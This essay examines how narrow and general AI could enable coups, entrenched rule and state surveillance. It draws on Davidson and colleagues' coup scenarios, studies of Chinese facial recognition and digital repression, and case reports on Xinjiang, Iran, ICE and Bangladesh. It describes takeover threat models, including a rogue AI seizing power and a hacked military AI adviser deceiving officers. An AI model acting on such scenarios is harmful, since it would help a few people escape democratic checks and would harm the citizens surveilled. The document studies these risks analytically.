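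A plotter who couldn't capture the army's weapons might build his own. In this scenario, a company's AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and AI systems replace all its employees. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has his robots mass-produce tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital. Of the four military routes that Davidson and colleagues describe, only this one works if the army has no autonomous weapons.

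In the scenario of a secret arms programme, secrecy depends on having no human witnesses. An arms programme normally employs researchers, builders, machinists and drivers for years, and any of them might talk. General AI could replace them all. A narrow system might design a better wing or run a machine tool, but the factory would still need human workers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Weapons may therefore become easier to hide, although the people who made them could still reveal them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such arsenals to follow a period in which AI systems doing research hugely accelerate technological progress.

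Without general AI, this route is limited to creating a personal guard outside the regular army, as rulers have done for centuries. Davidson and colleagues mention that a head of state could misuse military procurement to equip such a guard. Drones would let a smaller guard do more.

### Coups and backsliding by familiar means

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without AI. Leaders have also dismantled democracies by gradually removing the checks on their own power, which political scientists call backsliding. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as relatively mature democracies where this has happened. So no step in this route strictly needs general AI, though general AI could make each step easier.

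In one scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under one agency and keeps a huge AI workforce for himself. He uses this workforce to plan his election campaigns, sue selected opponents and stage a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. AI could also replace officials who might otherwise refuse or report his orders.

Narrow systems could help with enforcement. Governments have many legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff. Software that compares tax returns with bank records could find irregularities among opposition donors, and a loyal prosecutor could then pursue only those donors. Davidson told AXRP that running a surveillance state also involves many fairly narrow tasks. This would make it hard for a supplier to sell useful AI to a government and still prevent the government from using it to centralise power.

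But a narrow system can't draft an emergency decree, win over a doubtful judge or decide which institution to attack next. Leaders have always had people to do those jobs, and an elected leader can usually find enough of them. Under a limited ban, he could also give these people language models, for example to search old statutes for forgotten powers.

Davidson and colleagues also describe a military version, in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A strict ban on general AI would remove the adviser, because a narrow system such as a target-recognition program can't advise officers on whether to resist. But plotters have long been able to spread the same message more simply, by seizing the radio station.

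### What very small coups depended on

Coups have succeeded with very few people. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They infer that military AI could make a coup possible long before it replaces the whole army.

Such small forces can win only if the rest of the army does nothing. Davidson explained this on AXRP using the work of Naunihal Singh, who wrote *Seizing Power*, a book on coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them want to be on the winning side. Plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, and if nobody objects in public, this soon becomes true. A tenth of an army can therefore defeat a majority that supports the government, as long as the government's supporters don't know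 they are the majority.

The three cases are weak evidence about established democracies. They are successes picked from a long history, so they don't show how often ten soldiers try and fail. The February 1964 coup in Gabon (which Davidson et al. date to 1963) hardly counts as a success, because French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days. In Dahomey, Soglo had himself taken power in a coup, so soldiers had good reason to believe that another could work.

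In an established democracy, soldiers expect their colleagues to defend the constitution, so they would probably not join a small force that seized a broadcaster. Davidson and colleagues accept that even attempted military coups are rare in such countries. Governing is also harder than taking the capital. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction with its rule.

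He worries that automation could change what soldiers expect. He suggested on the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need only 10% of the army's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Many narrow AI weapons would also stay idle without orders, but the officers who give those orders could still decide to resist. The small coups of the past are therefore weak evidence about established democracies unless machines have replaced most of the people in the army, which narrow systems can't do.

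### A company that outgrows the state

Davidson and colleagues set aside some other routes without judging how plausible they are. Someone might release a rogue AI that seized power and gave it to that person, which clearly needs general AI. AI might become so persuasive that its owner could talk people into giving him control of the government. An AI company might grow faster than the rest of the country until it owned nearly everything. It could do this legally and without violence, by reinvesting trillions of dollars of revenue and putting its AI workforce into one industry after another.

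The company could do this only by replacing labour in general. Suppose narrow systems did 80% of a firm's work instantly and for free. People would still have to do the other 20%, so the same staff could produce at most five times as much. To produce more than that, the firm would have to hire more people or automate the remaining work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what could happen once AI and robots remove this limit. In one simple example, each automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are doing so, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years. If a company with 1% of a country's output grew at this rate while everyone else grew by 2% a year, it would produce half of the country's output after about 18 years.

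That would give a government several elections in which to tax the company or break it up. Davidson and colleagues warn that antitrust cases often take many years and that US law allows monopolies that don't behave anti-competitively. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think industrial output could eventually double within months, which would leave much less time.

Replacing human labour in general would also take away much of ordinary people's bargaining power. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human work. Workers can strike, and soldiers and officials can refuse to serve. Governments that depend on taxing their citizens also have a reason to keep them prosperous. Davidson and colleagues argue that a ruler with AI workers could do without the cooperation of these people, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens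 prosperous. They compare this to the resource curse, in which governments that depend on oil or minerals often become less accountable.

Narrow systems are more likely to move bargaining power from one group of workers to another. A port operator that installs automatic cranes no longer has to fear a strike by crane drivers, but it depends more on the few technicians who maintain them. The oil comparison suggests an exception, because if one industry earns enough, a ruler can stop needing his citizens' taxes without replacing their labour. The ruler of a small country with an extremely profitable narrow AI business could end up in that position. He would still need soldiers and police, who could bargain with him even if taxpayers could not.

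### From inequality to permanent rule

Narrow AI could also make a few people very rich, but economic inequality alone arguably wouldn't let them rule everyone else. Over the last few centuries, slaves, women and colonised peoples won better treatment despite starting with little power. On this view, they owed it mainly to the moral concerns of existing elites and to public opinion in rich countries. Britain, for example, made large sacrifices to end the slave trade. As long as poor people keep their political power, they can use it to make the rich share their wealth. Inequality is then dangerous mainly because it makes a political system easier to subvert and totalitarian rule more likely.

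This conflicts with the claim about bargaining power. If people have rights mainly because of moral pressure, they could lose their economic value and still keep those rights. But moral pressure works best on rulers who care what the public thinks or can lose office over it, so it would be a poor defence against someone who had removed the other checks.

In the same argument, an elite with AI advanced enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no opponent can successfully resist, might keep power indefinitely. The elite could shrink as it handed more of the work of control to machines, in the most extreme case to a single immortal dictator who ruled the world.

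Narrow systems probably can't give anyone that kind of lead over the whole world. Rival states can copy a system, look for its weaknesses or compete in a field it doesn't cover. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control of the Soviet Union. That was about as large an advantage as a single technology has ever given. Within one country, a government needs less of an advantage because it already commands the police and the army. Better surveillance could turn a large lead over its opponents into one they can't overcome.

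The ruling group could also shrink, but not to a single dictator. Making its rule permanent would be even harder. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could use AI to preserve their goals and pursue them far into the future. But a narrow system can't govern for a dead leader, so his allies would have to agree on a successor. The Kim family in North Korea has passed down power twice without AI, although each succession gives insiders a chance to change the regime.

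### How likely the scenarios are

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would control the most powerful AI. He was less sure that a company's leader would do something truly egregious, or that the plan would work technically. Two such steps at 40% each would give a combined chance of 16%. He wondered whether his figure should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or the government.

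The figure is for coups that use far more powerful AI than either ban would allow, so it can't be used as an estimate for narrow systems. It also can't cover routes that nobody has thought of, and Davidson and colleagues say their list is incomplete.

Some of their proposed precautions would also work for weapons that use narrow AI. No single person should direct enough of them to stage a coup, and the army should buy them from several suppliers. But a government has to be willing to accept these limits, and a leader could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put his own allies in charge of AI companies.

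Davidson told AXRP that autocracies such as China and Russia are at very large risk, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps. Such a leader mostly still has to watch his opponents, prosecute them selectively and protect himself from insiders. General AI would help him do all three, but he could do them without it.

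## Statistical studies of digital surveillance, protest and regime survival

Chinese police bought facial recognition on a huge scale in the 2010s, and economists can use the public record of their contracts to test whether it reduced unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines those contracts with news reports of unrest and software companies' records. Facial recognition is a narrow system, and the data end in 2020, before language models were in wide use, so the results concern technology that even a strict ban on general AI would leave legal.

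The reports of unrest come from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. It recorded 9,267 local events in China between 2014 and 2020. Beraja and colleagues sorted these into protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott something). They compared prefectures, the level of local government below the province. The average prefecture had 2.4 events per quarter, of which only 0.6 were protests. A few places had far more unrest than the rest, and they strongly influence the results.

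To find the purchases, Beraja and colleagues searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. They found 28,023 contracts with police, border guards, domestic security offices and "smart city" departments. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. Their method counts any deal between such an agency and one of these companies, so some contracts may have had little to do with watching people.

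### Unrest and police purchases

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), the number of contracts in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. Purchases of high-resolution cameras followed the same pattern, but the effect was about twice as large.

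Beraja and colleagues allowed for differences in income, population and government revenue, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police. They also used the weather as a cause of unrest unrelated to police plans, since a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home and a flood can cause hardship that people protest about. If police buy more surveillance technology after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest probably led to the purchase.

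Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, because a storm makes no difference on a day when nobody has a reason to protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore combined 18 weather measurements with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and had an algorithm choose the most useful combinations. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and when they repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was only 0.24, which is probably closer to the true effect.

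### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues found that weather that normally leads to unrest had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. They used weather because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it would be misleading. Where police owned an average amount, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they owned one standard deviation more, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less.

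They ran the same test on other things a prefecture might have had more of. The ranges below are calculated from their results and cover versions of the test with different controls.

| What the prefecture had one standard deviation more of | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by security agencies | 25–29% |
| That facial recognition combined with surveillance cameras | 62–70% |
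| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | About 5%, which could be chance |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | About 1%, which could be chance |

The third row is a placebo test. Purchases by hospitals and schools were not associated with less unrest, as they should have been if well-run prefectures simply had calmer streets and newer technology. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest either, which suggests that the software made the difference. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) quotes Beraja as saying that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest".

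The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The weather varied by chance, but police chose how much technology to buy, so some other feature of the places that bought heavily could explain the result. Allowing for earlier police hiring left the estimate almost unchanged. But in average weather, prefectures with a larger combined stock of cameras and facial recognition had more unrest, probably because unrest had led them to buy both.

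Beraja and colleagues also had to rely on news reports from a country that controls its media. They argue that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and that GDELT's counts are very similar to those of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. They also found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently from one another. These are good reasons to trust the data, but police with better surveillance might also be better at keeping reporters away, in which case reported protests would fall more than actual protests.

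Facial recognition probably reduced local unrest in China, though nobody knows precisely by how much. Beraja and colleagues claim that some of the state's power to coerce people comes from AI, but they warn against reading more into the result and do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### Fewer patrol officers, more arrests

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This supports the theory that a ruler can use narrow AI to replace people who watch but still needs people to interpret what the AI finds. The change would take years to reshape a police force, because it affected new recruits and the average prefecture hired only 59 a year.

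*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examines how digital surveillance changes governments' use of repression and public spending. A dictator who can't tell which citizens want to overthrow him has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. If he can identify the radicals through surveillance, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare how a county changed after it got the system with how other counties changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for teaching political analysis, surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods. The method assumes that the counties would have changed in the same way without surveillance. That may be wrong if officials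 who expected trouble installed surveillance first, since they would probably have arrested more people anyway.

Xu's result matters for a ruler's relations with his allies as well as with the public. In selectorate theory, a ruler with a small coalition has little reason to provide public goods, and fear of an uprising is one of the few reasons he has. If surveillance removes that fear, he can spend more on the officers and officials he depends on.

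### How repression spoils training data

Xu assumes that surveillance can reveal what people really think. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression itself makes this harder, and calls this the "authoritarian data problem". A censorship program has to learn from examples of posts to remove. Under heavy repression, most people who would criticise the government say nothing or disguise their meaning, so there are few clear examples. When a crisis comes and people suddenly speak openly, much of what they write differs from the examples the program learned from.

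Yang tested this in an experiment using data on censorship in China. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), an AI censor became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. Its accuracy dropped further during crises, when a government would need it most.

Collecting more posts from the same frightened population doesn't easily solve the problem. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms and more computing power wouldn't be enough either. Data from freer countries, where people say what they think, does help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, points out that this data also has limits, because the coded language people use on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like political argument on X or Facebook.

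The choice of ban could matter here. Under a strict ban, a government would have to train a separate censorship program, largely on its own distorted data, while a limited ban would let it start from a language model already trained on political arguments from all over the world. That model might still miss local codes, but it would recognise open criticism.

Yang's results don't conflict with the evidence on facial recognition, because the two kinds of program learn different things. People's faces look much the same on camera whether they are frightened or contented, so more surveillance gives facial recognition programs more training data.

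Even when a surveillance program has good data, the police must decide how much suspicion is enough for them to act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that rulers therefore face a dilemma. In an invented example, a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 protest organisers. A program that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will list 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. Arresting them all could start the revolt that the police want to prevent. If the police raise the threshold until the program flags only 0.01% of innocent people, it will list only about 1,000 of them, but it may miss half of the organisers. According to the article, governments swing between the two settings, as China's has done.

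The deterrent effect of surveillance may also wear off. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025, still under review late that year) argue that people who know they are under surveillance follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, the same researchers ran two survey experiments in China, asking more than 2,000 people how willing they were to accept four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with street cameras. They argue that people's reactions depend on both how intrusive the measure is and how aware they are that the state means to control them. Surveys on this subject have the same weakness as an autocrat's own data, because people who fear surveillance may also be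 careful about what they tell a researcher.

Beraja and colleagues studied unrest. Joining unrest is riskier than breaking an everyday rule, so people may get used to the danger more slowly. But the data cover only seven years, and much of the technology was new. After twenty years of face matching, protesters may have found ways around it or given up protesting.

### Companies that sell surveillance

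Repression also helped the companies that supplied it. Beraja and colleagues found that companies that won a police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The likely reason is that police contracts give companies data, such as video from street cameras, that they can also use to train other products. Most of these products, however, were modest improvements.

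Politically connected companies might win such contracts and also grow faster. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared them with companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest. In most versions of the test, police contracts still led to more software. In one version, which adjusted for company and contract size, the difference shrank to about four products and could have been due to chance. Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling of a very low rate.

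"AI-tocracy" concludes that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, the contracts help companies improve it, and the better software helps police prevent unrest. The study tested these steps separately, and nobody has yet shown how much each cycle strengthens the state. In China, the cycle also depends on a large technology industry, which most autocracies lack.

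Other rulers can import the resulting surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected announcements of international surveillance-AI deals from 2008 to 2021 and found 1,488 among the world's 100 largest economies. China sold to 83 countries in 238 deals, compared with 57 countries in 211 deals for the United States.

Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 surveillance AI deals each, against 18.2 for mature democracies, which are generally richer. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots, would suggest. After accounting for China's sales of other advanced technology, Beraja and colleagues found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to these countries than to mature democracies. American exports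 showed no such pattern.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports of other advanced technology. The purchases from China tended to come when elections were becoming less fair and other democratic institutions were weakening. Little other statistical evidence connects narrow AI with seizure, in this case by dismantling legal checks.

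The connection may not be causal. A leader who has decided to harass the opposition will probably buy cameras around the same time, and he might have succeeded without them. The data on deals come from company announcements and news reports, which don't show whether a system worked or whether anyone used it against the opposition. The two results are also hard to compare because this paper defines unrest far more broadly than *AI-tocracy* does, counting events such as investigations and expressions of disapproval.

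### Whether digital repression keeps regimes in power

Fewer protests in a Chinese prefecture don't necessarily make the national government safer. *AI-tocracy* cannot show whether they do, because it covers a single regime that stayed in power throughout. Testing this requires comparing many regimes, including some that fell.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, compared dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. Their index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of how far each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and replaced foreign social media with platforms it controlled. The index doesn't include facial recognition, and a government can do some of these things without AI, so the study is a test of digital control in general and only indirectly of narrow AI.

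Digital repression seemed to reduce protest. When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points from the usual 58%. Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings increased along with digital repression. They think this is because surveillance helps governments find people to punish, and Xu's evidence on arrests fits that explanation. In Dragu and Lupu's model, however, massacres become less common as preventive technology improves.

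The results for survival are much weaker. Among dictatorships, each extra point on the score was associated with an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a third from the 3.7% average. But when Frantz and colleagues used two other standard statistical methods, the result was no longer significant. When they compared the same regime over time as its digital repression increased, they found an effect close to zero.

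Following one regime over time is usually more convincing than comparing different regimes. China and Mozambique differ in wealth, party organisation and much else that affects how long a government lasts, and a secure regime may simply be better able to afford digital repression. Following a single regime removes the differences that stay constant. But the sample contained only 41 collapses in roughly 1,100 regime-years, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit to survival, and the effect remains unknown.

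Digital repression could reduce protest without making regimes last longer, because most protests were harmless to the government. Protests occurred in more than half of all regime-years, but regimes fell in fewer than one in 25. Preventing some protests would therefore change little unless they included the few that could have brought the government down. Local officials who suppress every small protest may even leave the central government worse informed. Some scholars think China's leaders tolerate news of local unrest because they learn from it where officials are governing badly.

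Frantz and colleagues also challenge the idea that rulers should fear insiders most. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% of those that fell, and protests ended 23%. If that trend continues, technology that controls crowds will matter more to rulers than we would expect from Svolik's figures, which stop in 2008.

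But the recent percentages are based on few cases, perhaps four coups and nine or ten uprisings. Frantz and colleagues counted the fall of regimes, whereas Svolik counted the fall of leaders, including those like Khrushchev whose regimes survived. A ruler who wants to stay in power has to worry about both kinds of removal.

Frantz and colleagues think that digital tools help rulers monitor insiders. China's censors, for example, often leave posts about local corruption online so that leaders can see how officials are performing. But neither they nor Beraja and colleagues test statistically whether surveillance prevents coups. This would be very hard to measure, because a conspiracy that the security services stop early may never become public.

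## Case reports of state surveillance systems

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help choose whom to investigate. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. By 2019, the government was holding up to a million of them in political indoctrination camps, according to credible estimates.

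Two sets of evidence show how the platform worked. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company reverse-engineered a copy of the phone app officials used to access the platform. Because the researchers had no password and never connected to the central system, they could see what officials had to record and which tasks they were assigned, but not how the system picked suspects. Later in 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published secret government documents called the China Cables, including four bulletins on the platform's daily use. China's government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents said they matched the official templates completely.

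### From a flag to a camp

The platform collected data from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and from sensors that recorded the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on checkpoints, visitor registers at schools and housing estates, and apparently parcel deliveries. It monitored electricity use and petrol stations. Officials added details from home visits, including the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres. The platform linked these records to each person's national identity number, so police could track someone through their phone, identity card and car.

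Much of the system seems to have run on simple rules. If the person driving a car was not its registered owner, for example, the app told an officer to investigate. An investigation could also follow if someone used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to somebody else or left their home district without permission. Human Rights Watch found that the app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, as well as habits such as often avoiding the front door. Officers also had to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number.

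An officer assigned one of these tasks would check the person and send a report back through the app. The authorities also produced lists of people for officials to assess for detention. People who were not detained might still be under house arrest, confined to their district or barred from public places. Checkpoints received alerts in real time and could stop people on the list. Under Mao Zedong, the state had tied nearly everyone to their place of registration. Human Rights Watch argues that the new system restored much of that control, but with different levels of restriction, so that most workers could still travel to their jobs.

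One bulletin records what happened to 24,412 people whom the platform flagged over about a week in June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown and reports that those flagged lived in four parts of southern Xinjiang.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 |
| Detained on criminal charges | 706 |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
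| Not yet dealt with | 5,508 |
| Remainder, by subtraction | 419 |

Police detained two-thirds of the people on the list, or 87% of those they had already dealt with. At most 419 people, about 2%, may have received no penalty. Officials formally checked every name but cleared almost nobody. ICIJ reports mostly practical reasons for not detaining people. Some had disappeared, and some had died while other people went on using their identity cards.

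It is less clear how much of this was artificial intelligence. One of ICIJ's experts described the platform as a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment. Human Rights Watch thought it might be cruder than the authorities claimed, and could not tell whether the central system used more advanced algorithms. If Human Rights Watch is right, narrow AI contributed face matching and perhaps a few other tools, and the rest was a large database and a list of rules that programmers could have written decades ago. In that case, a ban on narrow AI would have left most of the platform in place.

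### The staff it took

From 2014 Xinjiang's government sent 200,000 officials and employees of state companies to visit residents regularly and report on them. From 2016 it also made officials stay in Muslim families' homes. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in the year after Chen Quanguo became party secretary in August 2016. Xinjiang had about 24 million people. East Germany had 16 million in 1989, when its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a larger number of informers.

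So the platform did not reduce the number of people the government needed, at least at first. Each flag created more work, and one official complained that colleagues had "worked so hard" that their eyes were red. "AI-tocracy" found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, but it studied ordinary departments, which could reduce patrols, whereas Xinjiang's government was trying to investigate a whole population.

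The app also monitored its users. It recorded officers' locations when they submitted reports and scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. During the same campaign, the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. This is direct evidence that software can help a ruler control the lower ranks of his coalition. It is little evidence about controlling generals or members of the Politburo, because they don't carry out home visits.

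The case also cannot show that the platform kept the Communist Party in power. The party had governed Xinjiang since 1949 and could bring in police and money from the rest of China. The platform probably made resistance in the region much harder to organise, but the party was in no obvious danger of losing control without it.

### Why false alarms don't stop such a government

The invented city in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* has 1,000 protest organisers among 10 million people. Suppose its police have a program that correctly flags 99% of organisers and correctly clears 99% of everyone else.

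| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 1,000 | 990 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,980 |

Only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser. This evidence would not meet the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, let alone the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt. A second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people, so only about half of those still flagged would be organisers. A third such test would raise that share to 99%. In practice, the mistakes are usually related. For instance, a man who borrows his cousin's phone might break one rule about phones and another about relatives.

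A government willing to detain innocent people could still find the program useful. If it picked people at random, it would have to detain 9.9 million to catch 990 organisers. With the program, it would have to detain about 101,000, or 1% of the population. The Chinese government may have detained nearly 8% of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, so having to detain 1% would not have deterred it.

Working through the list would still take about 900 officers a full year if two officers spent a day on each name. Mass arrests might also provoke a revolt. Xinjiang's government could take that risk because most of its targets belonged to a minority that makes up about 1% of China's population, and the soldiers and police who would have faced a revolt mostly came from the majority. A ruler who detained 1% of all families, including his soldiers' families, would be in much more danger. Inaccurate software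 is therefore most useful to a ruler against a group outside his coalition.

### Iran's dress rules

Iran used cameras to punish people without arresting them. In September 2022, protests spread across the country after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had detained her over her headscarf. In April 2023, police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who broke the dress rules. According to police figures cited by Amnesty International, by mid-June police had sent nearly a million text messages warning that cameras had caught women unveiled in cars, and had confiscated about 2,000 vehicles.

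The government later added an app called Nazer. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that police and approved members of the public could use it to submit the number plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman, along with the place and time. The app then alerted police and could trigger a text message to the car's owner. The mission also described drones that the authorities used to watch for unveiled women in public places, and facial recognition software that they had reportedly installed at the gate of a Tehran university.

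Matching a number plate to an owner and a face to an identity card are narrow tasks that don't need a language model. The system needed fewer officers than street patrols and avoided street arrests that bystanders might resist. But it did not make women obey. In December 2024 the government suspended a harsher dress law just before it was due to take effect, and during 2025 many women in Tehran went out without a headscarf. The threat of a fine or a confiscated car is much weaker when thousands of women ignore the rule together than when one woman does so alone.

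Iran's government stayed in power even after it lost control over headscarves. Years of camera surveillance did not prevent protests over the falling currency from spreading across the country from late December 2025. The government survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot, and security forces put the protests down in January by killing thousands of people.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

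Companies in the United States sell much of the same kind of data that Xinjiang's officials collected door to door. *American Dragnet* (2022), by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, found that data brokers sold utility records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. With these records, ICE could learn the new addresses of about three-quarters of US adults when they connected gas, electricity, phone or internet services. ICE had also run face recognition searches on the driving-licence photographs of about a third of adults.

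Government agencies can also buy data instead of asking a court for a warrant. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover location data that apps collect and brokers sell. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had bought such data without following the department's privacy rules.

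Case-management software brings the records together. Palantir, which builds data systems for governments, has supplied ICE's case-management system since 2014. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay it about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help choose people for deportation and track whether they have left. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current.

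ICE's growth fits what happened in Xinjiang. In January 2026 the department said ICE had more than doubled its force, from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000, after Congress gave it tens of billions of dollars. Better software gave ICE more addresses to visit, and it still needed officers to visit them.

The American system differs from Xinjiang's mainly in the legal and political limits on it. People can challenge detention in court, journalists can publish the contracts, and voters can replace the government that signed them. ICE's software has helped the government arrest people, but no one has shown that it has made the government harder to remove. Yet the records cover citizens as well as migrants, and a president who wanted to pursue his opponents would find much of the technical work already done. The system would therefore become much more dangerous if those legal and political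 limits failed.

### Protests and a collapse under surveillance

In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people believed that pandemic barriers had kept residents from escaping. Protests began in Urumqi, one of the most heavily watched cities in the world, and spread within days to Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and a few in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

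Surveillance software flags people who differ from their neighbours, but lockdowns had given hundreds of millions of ordinary people the same complaint at the same time. Few of the protesters had a record of activism, and many learned about the protests from videos that spread faster than censors removed them. In Granovetter's terms, so many people had become willing to join a small crowd that arresting a few organisers beforehand would probably have made little difference.

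The cameras and phone records were more useful after the protests. Police telephoned or visited people whose phones had been nearby, and detained some of them. In December the government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions, though it was also under economic pressure to do so. The protesters may have helped change that policy, but no part of the party or the army sided with them, and the government's hold on power did not visibly weaken.

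Surveillance did not keep Bangladesh's government in power. Under Sheikh Hasina, prime minister from 2009, a national monitoring centre could intercept phone calls and internet traffic, and the government bought more interception equipment from foreign companies. In July 2024 students began protesting against a quota system for government jobs. The government shut down the internet, imposed a curfew and ordered a crackdown. The United Nations estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died in the crackdown, but the protests grew. In early August the army's commanders decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce the curfew, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India.

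Her surveillance was mostly interception and may have used little AI, so we can't infer from her fall how a system like Xinjiang's would have performed. But it isn't clear that better software would have saved her, because by August she knew who many of the organisers were and police had already detained several of their leaders. She fell when the army stopped enforcing her orders, much as Ceaușescu had in Romania.

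### Where language models have come in

The main parts of the Xinjiang and Iranian systems are narrow AI or ordinary software, and most predate capable language models. General-purpose models have been used in surveillance mainly for tasks that involve reading and writing.

In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published a list of its AI uses, which includes a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarise and translate tips that the public sends to ICE. Summarising lets the same staff get through more tips, but it doesn't find people the tips don't mention.

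In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose users had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for calls to protest in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on another company's openly available model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning an account whose user had asked for help planning a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. Other banned users had asked for proposals for tools to scan social media for political and religious content.

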